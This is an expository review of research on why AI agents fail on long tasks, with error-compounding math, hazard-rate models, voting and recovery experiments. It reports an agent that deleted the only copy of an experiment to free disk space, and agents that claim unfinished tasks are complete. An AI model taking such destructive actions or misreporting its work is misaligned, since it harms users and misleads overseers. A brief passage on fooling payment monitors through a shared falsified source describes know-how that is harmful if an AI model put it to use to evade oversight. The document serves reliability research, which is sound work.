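# Why autonomous AI agents fail on long tasks, and how they recover, when conditions change or an opponent interferes

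## What counts as failure and recovery in a long task

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, seeing the results and choosing the next action. People use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and one task can take hundreds of actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reviews measurements in which the length of task that agents can finish has grown roughly exponentially across model generations. Long tasks still go wrong in ways that short ones do not. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) lists typical complaints that the model forgets, reports a task complete when it isn't, and brings back a bug it had already fixed.

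Some of these failures may be lasting limits, and others may already be disappearing. To tell them apart, we need to define failure carefully, because quite different events lead to the same bad result.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. The model is connected to a harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and controls what text it receives. The harness assembles a text containing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model reads the text and produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model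 writes a final message.

A model's context is the text it can read at a given step. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Codex sends the full history with each one. Training gave the model general knowledge, but its only information about this task is in the context and any notes or files it can open. The context has a maximum size. When a run gets close to it, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. The model loses any detail that the shorter version omits, unless it can look that detail up again.

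Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write the loop as three equations:

$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

At step $t$ the model $\pi$ takes the context $c_t$ and produces a decision $u_t$. The decision changes the true state of the environment from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and yields an observation $o_{t+1}$, which the harness adds to the context. The trajectory is the full record of contexts, decisions and observations. The model acts on $c_t$ alone, and $c_t$ can be wrong about $s_t$.

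### One run, four failures

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one over several days, while staff keep editing them. The agent must copy every record except those the finance team has marked as disputed, delete nothing, and report when the two databases match.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and its budget. An agent can therefore reach the outcome and still fail, for example by moving a disputed record it was not allowed to move. If an agent gets stuck and stops to ask the manager, it has not completed the task, but it has ended safely.

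**Accumulating errors.** An early mistake can lead to others even when each step follows sensibly from the one before. The agent looks at twenty records, all from the London office, and concludes that dates put the day first. Its notes mention a Boston office, which puts the month first, but it writes a conversion script that assumes the London format. The script swaps day and month in the Boston records, except where this would give an impossible date, such as one in a 25th month, which it silently corrects. The agent then writes a rule that finds duplicate customers by name and date of birth, and the rule merges the records of different people.

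Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as an error if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task off any path that could still succeed. By this definition, running the script was an error, but looking at twenty records was not. Unrelated mistakes also add up, since every further step is another chance to make one.

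**Lost state.** State means the facts about the environment and the task that an agent must know to act correctly. After about 300 tool calls, the context fills up and the harness compacts it. The shorter version keeps the count of finished batches but drops the rule about disputed records, so the agent moves those records, which is a reasonable decision given what it can read.

A fact can also stay in the context and stop being true. The agent reads a customer's address at 10:00, a clerk corrects it at 10:20, and at 11:00 the agent writes the old address into the new database. In one of the tests of this kind in *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), the location of a clinic session changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page added nothing, in 2 of 16 when the page carried a reminder to check the source, and in 15 of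 16 when it displayed the current location. So the model could use the current location when the page showed it, but mostly did not look it up.

An agent can **misread feedback**, which is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as an error message, a test result, or silence. Suppose an agent is copying customer records to a new database in batches. The database stores all 500 rows of batch 212, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, concludes that nothing was written, and sends the batch again, which duplicates 500 customers. The agent couldn't tell from the timeout whether the rows had been stored, but it could have found out by counting them.

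*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of recovery in office software, created this situation on purpose. In five workflows with no protection against duplicates, automatic retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials. In a database migration, it duplicated nothing because the database's rules blocked the second attempt. How much harm a misreading does depends on the environment as well as the agent.

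**Interference by an opponent.** A former contractor whose account still works wants the migration to fail. The contractor waits until the agent has checked a batch, then alters records in it. The agent's notes still mark the altered records as correct.

In the trajectory, this last case looks just like the clerk's correction at 10:20. Interference differs from the other three modes in its cause, and it can produce any of them. We can usually tell those three apart by checking what was in the agent's context when it took the wrong step. If a fact it needed was missing or out of date, the agent had lost state. If the environment's reply was in the context but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it, the agent misread feedback. If the context held everything the agent needed and it still chose badly, it made a plain error, which accumulates once later steps build on it.

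Real runs mix all of these, and other researchers divide them more finely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has seven categories, and Rahman and colleagues have 88, grouped into ten families. But fine divisions are hard to apply consistently. When two AI judges sorted the same mistakes for Rahman and colleagues, their agreement was 0.66 on the ten families and only 0.30 on the 88 categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

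### What recovery consists of

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (the part of the system's state that is now wrong) and a failure (the moment when users get wrong service). It calls an error latent until something detects it. Research on agents uses "error" more loosely, for the wrong step as well as the wrong data it leaves behind, but the same sequence applies. In the database run, the bad script is the fault and the swapped birth dates are a latent error. The failure comes when the company sends someone the wrong invoice. Recovery has to happen before then, and it has four parts, each of which can go wrong separately.

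The first step in recovery is noticing the error. At the end of the week, the agent compares totals and finds 500 rows too many. That check reveals the duplicates from batch 212 but not the swapped dates, since 3 April and 4 March are both valid birthdays.

Then the agent has to find the cause. The extra rows could come from the retry hundreds of steps earlier, from staff adding new customers, or from a miscount. If the agent wrongly attributes the extra rows to staff, it will leave the duplicates in place.

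The agent next undoes the damage or, where that is impossible, compensates for it with a further action. On the first day, it could have deleted the second copies. Clerks have since edited some of them, and deletion would destroy their work, so the agent has to merge each pair.

Finally it has to resume from a sound point with a corrected belief. If the agent still takes a timeout to mean "nothing was written", it will create new duplicates the next time the connection drops. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. A response to some sign of trouble followed in 34 of them, usually a new plan or another attempt, and none of the responses fully removed what had gone wrong. Typically the new plan changed the next action and kept the belief behind the old one. (The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't give a rate of successful recovery.)

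In practice, noticing a mistake and repairing it don't always go together. In the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because software tests expose a mistake when they fail and confirm the repair when they pass. That seems plausible, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

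An agent that can complete a task may still fail to recover when something goes wrong. Sah and colleagues ran each trial twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the trials where the normal run succeeded, the run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. The main experiment used two small open models, far weaker than the leading ones, so the exact success rates matter less than the gap between them, which also appeared in commercial models.

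### Errors that cannot be taken back

Sah and colleagues sort the effects of actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Writing a wrong value to a database row is reversible if the agent kept the old value. Emailing 500 customers that their accounts have moved is compensatable, because the agent cannot unsend the email but can send an apology. Wiping the old database with no backup is irreversible.

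Whether an error is reversible depends more on the situation than on the action. If a company keeps backups for thirty days, wiping its database is reversible for only that long. A latent error can therefore become irreversible if it goes unnoticed for long enough, which is one reason early detection matters.

Software can let an agent undo more of its actions, but not all of them. Zhuang and colleagues built a system that performs a rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier saved state and continues from there. The system restores the agent's context and workspace files together so that they still match, but it does not undo network requests or calls to outside services.

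Irreversible harm also complicates scoring. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task in the end. In one run they describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Three kinds of difficulty

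The equations above assume that the environment changes only when the agent acts. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous and notes that they suit coding, where the files wait while the model reasons. Customer records don't wait. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark built to capture this, keeps a simulated clock running while the model produces its answer, so that events can overtake it. The second equation then needs one more term, $e_t$, for everything else that happened during the step:

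$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t, e_t)$$

The source of $e_t$ matters. A dropped connection is a random fault. It occurs regardless of what the agent is doing, so spare copies and careful retries help, and a rare fault stays rare.

The clerks' edits are changes in the environment that are not aimed at the agent. They follow a pattern, since clerks work office hours and mostly edit the records of active customers. The agent can re-read a record just before writing to it, or ask the staff to pause their edits for an hour.

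The contractor chooses $e_t$ after watching the agent, in order to make it fail. An opponent who has found a weakness can exploit it every time, even if random faults would hit it only once in ten thousand steps. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults as malicious by the objective behind them, and note that an outside attack usually needs a weakness already present in the system. An opponent can also change methods once a defence works. A success rate measured under random faults, or among busy but well-meaning colleagues, is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do against someone who wants it to fail.

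### What would make a failure a lasting limit

A single bad score does not show that a model is incapable of something. In tests by Kadu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 missed the changed location in all 16 clinic bookings. But in another of their tests, where an insurance policy changed partway through a claim, it went back and re-checked without prompting and got 10 out of 10. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the clinic result does not show that the model was unable to re-check.

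A failure that persists as models, harnesses and feedback all improve would be stronger evidence of a lasting limit. One candidate is a mistake that causes irreversible damage before the agent could observe any sign of it. A more capable model would not help in that case, though a backup might. Another candidate is a contest in which opponents improve as fast as agents do.

Evidence that a failure is being overcome would be that newer agents fail less often on tasks of the same length and difficulty, and recover in more of the runs where they make a mistake. These gains would also hold in unfamiliar environments and against opponents who know the defences.

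The source of an improvement also matters. In the clinic test, the jump from 0 to 15 came from changing a web page, not the model. For a company moving its records, such a fix is as good as any other if someone can build it into the software the agent will use. But it is much weaker evidence that models are learning to keep track of a changing world. Chen and colleagues list separating the effects of the model from those of the harness among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

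## What the mathematics of accumulating errors shows

If an agent has a fixed chance of making a mistake at every step, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of success falls exponentially as the task gets longer. People use this argument to explain why agents fail at long tasks, and sometimes to predict that they always will. The arithmetic is correct, but the prediction also depends on how often agents recover from errors, whether the errors are independent, and whether someone is causing them deliberately.

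### Errors with no recovery

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step and $n$ the number of steps. Suppose errors at different steps are independent and the task succeeds only if every step is right. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

The proof in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) multiplies the chances of getting each step right, which independence allows. The upper bound then follows because $\log(1-\varepsilon)$ is never more than $-\varepsilon$.

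An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues calculate that its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, this happens at about 690 steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

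Real agents follow this curve only roughly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on four artificial tasks. The exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the task most like real agent work, where the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, the success rates of some strong models fell much faster than the curve predicts. Under the formula, doubling the length squares the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B followed chains of 8 links 87% of the time, so its success rate on 16 links should have been about 76%, but it was 13%.

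Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far) rises. But Mittal's average includes runs that had already gone wrong, where one wrong account balance makes the next ones wrong too. The drop is good evidence that these models rarely recovered, but it doesn't show whether runs with no errors yet were becoming more fragile.

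A longer task doesn't always offer more chances to fail. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on tasks that take people anything from under five minutes to over two hours. In software, the average score, which gave credit for partly completed work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Chen and colleagues call the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and think the evidence points to runs that either go well or go badly wrong.

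Errors that come in clusters can make the formula too pessimistic. If half of all runs are free of errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but 57% of runs now complete 100 steps, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would mostly fail anyway. Khanal and colleagues expect clustering to make long tasks harder, since a confused agent tends to stay confused, but this can happen only if runs can survive a mistake. For example, self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. It can affect the success rate a great deal when recovery is possible, but not when the first mistake is fatal, because the run has then already failed.

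### Adding recovery

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. The rate of errors that count falls to $\varepsilon(1-r)$, and

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With a 1% error rate and $r = 0.9$, the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would produce the same gain.

A recovery share of 0.9 is an assumption, and at least one small model recovers from far fewer of its errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks that involve long exchanges and tool use. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every explicit error and checked whether a later step had fixed it. Qwen3-8B recovered from 19% of its wrong steps. In the formula, that share raises success over 100 steps from 37% to only 44%. Leading models are far larger than Qwen3-8B and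 probably recover more often.

The formula also assumes that repairs happen immediately, whereas in practice errors often sit unnoticed while damage builds up. Wang and colleagues give a model that allows for this. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise stays as it is. (Here $r$ is a chance per step, rather than a share of all errors.)

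In the paper's illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated ($q$), and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently ($b$). With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% survive. The simple formula shows why. Recovery is five times as likely as permanent failure, so only one contamination in six is fatal. The effective failure rate is therefore 0.5% per step, and $0.995^{100}$ is about 61%.

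If damage becomes permanent twice as fast ($b$ = 10%), survival drops to about 45%, even though the agent is just as good at noticing and repairing mistakes. So the share of errors an agent repairs depends partly on its surroundings. The company moving its customer records could improve the odds by keeping backups for ninety days instead of thirty.

As long as some fixed share of errors goes uncorrected, the chance of success still approaches zero as tasks get longer. But real tasks are finite, so agents' usefulness in practice depends on whether error and recovery rates improve faster than the tasks people assign get longer.

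### When one mistake leads to more

In the basic formula, a mistake ends the task, but in many real tasks the agent carries on. The classic results on how much damage follows come from imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions.

Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. In the recordings the car is nearly always in the middle of its lane, and the model picks the wrong action there with probability $\varepsilon$. One wrong action takes the car to the edge of the road. No recording shows what to do from there, so the model may also get every later step wrong.

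A slip at step $t$ of a $T$-step task can then spoil all the steps that remain. Adding up the possible slips gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ mistakes when $\varepsilon T$ is small. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on the damage that grows with the square of task length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

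$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the learner's total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. They also point to problems in which the cost really does grow this fast.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a learner that can never recover from a mistake averages about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. If its errors were independent, it would average 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of a flawless run is the same in both cases, but the expected number of mistakes grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps when the learner can't recover.

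Ross and colleagues also give a remedy, called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged set of examples. After enough rounds the bound becomes, apart from a small constant,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most extra damage one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can steer back within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total damage grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the car has gone off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Training a learner on its own mistakes therefore helps only with mistakes the expert could recover from.

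*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that quadratic growth isn't inevitable even without this remedy. The result applies to learners that minimise log loss, as language models do when they learn to predict text. It assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only linearly with task length. Because the parameters are shared, all $T$ steps of a recording help the learner estimate the same rule, whereas a learner with a separate rule for each step would get only one example of each. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

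This assumes that the learner can represent the expert. When it can't, errors can start to multiply again. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), a learner could in principle still avoid this, but computationally efficient methods can improve on ordinary next-token prediction only up to a limit.

This matters for agents because a language model is first trained to imitate human text, which presumably contains few examples of someone recovering from the particular mistakes an AI agent makes. Developers have since moved towards the DAgger idea. Wang and colleagues mention one example, WebRL, which trains web agents on a curriculum built from their own failed attempts. I therefore read the quadratic result as a warning about one way of training, for which partial remedies exist, rather than as a limit on agents in general.

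### Half-lives

Steps are an awkward unit of task length because one agent may take fifty where another takes five. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of METR's results. Each agent has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$ per minute of human time, so its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

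$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. As with a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life, and how far it has already come makes no difference to the risk ahead. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

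The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon is $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5) = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for it. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

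Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The human data didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would lower that to about 6% at twelve hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

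In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. He had seen an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale $s$ stretches the curve, and the shape $k$ controls how the hazard changes during the task. At $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord was convinced because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

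The choice of $k$ makes a large difference away from the 50% point, as these values from the formula show:

| | $k = 1$ (constant hazard) | $k = 0.7$ | $k = 0.37$ (human estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at half the 50% horizon | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| Success at eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 20% | 5% |
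| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1.4% | 0.24% | 0.001% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means a higher success rate on very long tasks but a lower one on short tasks. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes. With $k = 0.7$, it would be that reliable only on tasks of less than a minute and a half.

The human column fits the long tasks well, since twelve hours is eight times an hour and a half and the table gives 22%. For short tasks it is absurd, because it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. The Weibull therefore can't hold for very short human tasks, and I wouldn't trust it for very short agent tasks either. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long as the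 Weibull's. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

Ord also observes that $k$ hardly changed as models improved. Newer agents had a lower hazard at every length, but the shape of their curve stayed about the same. Halving the hazard at all times doubles every horizon, whatever the shape of the curve, according to an addition to the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). So agents can keep taking on longer tasks without their curve becoming more like that of humans.

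### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hazard curve can fall over the course of a task even when agents aren't getting better as they go. A real fall in the hazard would be encouraging, because it might mean that agents settle into a task or correct early mistakes.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 8 hours for easy tasks and 1 hour for hard ones.

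| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

No run became safer as it went on, but the hazard appears to fall if you look only at the last column. Success drops by 29% over the first hour, but by only about 10% an hour between hours 4 and 8. This is because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its successes at 8 hours are almost entirely on easy ones, and the average comes to reflect the hazard on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

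Zhao proves the footnote's claim. If a Weibull curve fitted across many tasks has shape 0.7, the true shape within each task could be 0.7 or anything higher, including values above 1. A log-logistic curve leaves the same ambiguity. So a curve built from single runs, however precise, can't rule out that the hazard rises within each task. Hamilton's result correctly describes the average over tasks, but it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

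Repeated runs of the same task can help. In the example, the agent succeeds on 38% of 4-hour tasks. If these tasks were all equally difficult, it would succeed twice in a row on about 15% of them ($0.38^2$). Because their difficulty varies, it succeeds twice on 25%. This matches its success rate on 8-hour tasks because, with a constant hazard, doing a 4-hour task twice is exactly as risky as doing an 8-hour task of the same kind once.

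In general, if $m_2(t)$ is the chance that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed, Zhao shows that

$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

With $k = 1$, succeeding twice at tasks of a given length is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The equivalent single task is 2.7 times as long if the hazard falls as a task goes on, with $k = 0.7$, and 1.4 times as long if it rises, with $k = 2$. So $k$ can be estimated from the distance between the two curves.

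Zhao applied this to METR's published records, two overlapping sets of 170 and 228 tasks with tens of thousands of runs. The main analyses gave no significant evidence, for any model, that the hazard falls within tasks. In the older set, the evidence for all five leading models pointed towards a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The estimate of $1/k$ for GPT-5, for example, was 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54), where any value below 1 means a rising hazard.

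Results for the newer set are less clear. Nine of ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing and excluded those with estimated times.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent once we know how hard the task is. If runs succeed or fail together for some other reason, such as shared computer trouble, the hazard will appear to rise. The mix of easy and hard tasks also has to be the same at every length. And to read $k$ as describing what happens during a run, we have to assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. We can't test this with METR's data, because each task has only one length. Perhaps a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a human, and agents don't deteriorate during a run at all.

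We don't know whether an agent's risk rises or falls as it works through a task. Settling this would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths. Zhao cites a finding that matters either way. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task by the same agent all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a long task will therefore often fail it again, which suggests that the failure comes more from something in the task that the agent can't yet do than from bad luck accumulating over many steps. Better training might fix that, but running the agent again usually won't.

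### What an opponent changes

All these models treat errors as accidents. An opponent undermines retrying and voting, two standard remedies for accidental errors. The following examples illustrate this with invented numbers.

Suppose an agent plays the intruder in an authorised security test and must complete ten steps in sequence. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $a = 20\%$, and the agent can retry without limit. If nobody is watching, it eventually gets through every step, so its chance of completing all ten is 100%.

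Now add an active defender, a person or program that watches for an intruder and responds during the attempt. After each failed attempt there is a probability $d = 10\%$ that the defender notices and throws the agent out. The agent passes a step if it succeeds at once, or fails unnoticed and succeeds on the second try, and so on:

$$P(\text{step}) = \frac{a}{1-(1-a)(1-d)} = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8\times 0.9} = 71\%$$

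The chance for ten steps in a row is $0.714^{10}$, or 3.5%. The agent is as capable as before, but each retry now risks detection.

A more capable agent needs fewer retries. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the agent completes all ten steps 39% of the time. But if the defender also improves and notices 30% of failures, the figure drops to 7%. An agent's score on an undefended network is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a defended one, particularly if it succeeded by trying many things.

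In this example, attempts are assumed to be independent, only failures can reveal the agent, and detection ends the run. In reality, a defender might also notice a successful step, and an agent might learn from a failed one or stop before anyone notices.

The other remedy is voting, where, for example, three copies of a model answer each question and the majority answer is used. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently, then at least two are wrong at once only 0.03% of the time. In the worst case, any two wrong answers produce a wrong majority. Even then, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 97%.

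Voting has worked at a far larger scale. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks and 1,048,575 moves. For each move their system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by $k$ votes (this $k$ has nothing to do with the Weibull shape). If a model is right with probability $p$, and in the worst case its wrong answers all agree, the correct answer wins with probability

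$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves alone. If the model instead votes repeatedly on each move until one answer leads by three votes, its calculated chance rises to about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. A system that used this voting method completed all the moves without an error, using fairly small models.

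This is a clear counterexample to the idea that errors must defeat any AI system over enough steps. But the conditions were very favorable, because someone had already divided the task into tiny steps, the software could check whether two answers matched exactly, and only the system's own moves changed anything. Meyerson and colleagues worried that several voters might make the same error, and they discarded badly formatted answers partly because bad formatting suggests that the model is confused.

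An opponent can cause shared errors on purpose. Suppose three copies of an agent vote on whether a customer record is correct, but the former contractor has altered the record they all read. All three will approve it, and so would three hundred copies. If every step has to be right, the contractor needs to plant only one error in 100 steps to make the task fail, so the 97% figure no longer applies.

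Any pair of checks has the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance that both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first has. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but may miss the full 10% if they read the same falsified record.

Voting protects better against an opponent when the voters look at different evidence, because the opponent then has to falsify several sources at once. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of legitimate payments, while the best rule that counted votes had to block 7.4% to be equally safe.

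## Experiments on agents' own mistakes and lost information

Records of finished runs rarely show whether one mistake makes the next more likely, because an agent that has made many mistakes is often working on a hard task and would probably have made more anyway. Experiments can separate the two explanations by keeping the task fixed and changing only what the model reads.

### A task with nothing to plan

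Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which a model can fail only at execution, meaning carrying out a plan it already has. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs, and the sequence of words is the plan.

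They scored the models in two ways. A run is flawless up to a given turn if every total so far is right. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model changed the total by the right amount, so an old mistake doesn't count against it again. For example, if the true total is 57, the model has wrongly reported 60, and the next word is worth −12, then 48 is a correct step.

With reasoning switched off, all but the smallest of seven open models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but they made mistakes when they had to keep a running total while looking numbers up. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones had the knowledge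 they needed.

### How one mistake leads to another

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, either because the growing context made the task harder or because the models' own mistakes did. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers they wrote in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context is equally long in every version, so if accuracy falls as the share of wrong answers rises, the wrong answers are the cause. Any decline that remains when the whole history is correct comes from the length of the context.

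Both effects appeared, but only the effect of length went away in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this second effect, self-conditioning, comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way. After many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at producing likely continuations.

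A model can also carry an old mistake forward without making any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered its answers. Over 20 runs, it numbered 8,000 answers without an error. Serval then changed one number in the model's history to make it ten too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps. The experimenter already knew the correct number, but a working agent would need another reliable source, such as a count of the rows in the database migration.

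These tests are strong evidence about cause, because the runs differ only in the text the researchers changed. They are much weaker evidence of how often self-conditioning spoils real work. The word task gives no feedback when a total is wrong, while real software often returns an error message. Each turn also has only one right answer, and the task gives no credit for going back to fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues call progress on the word task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

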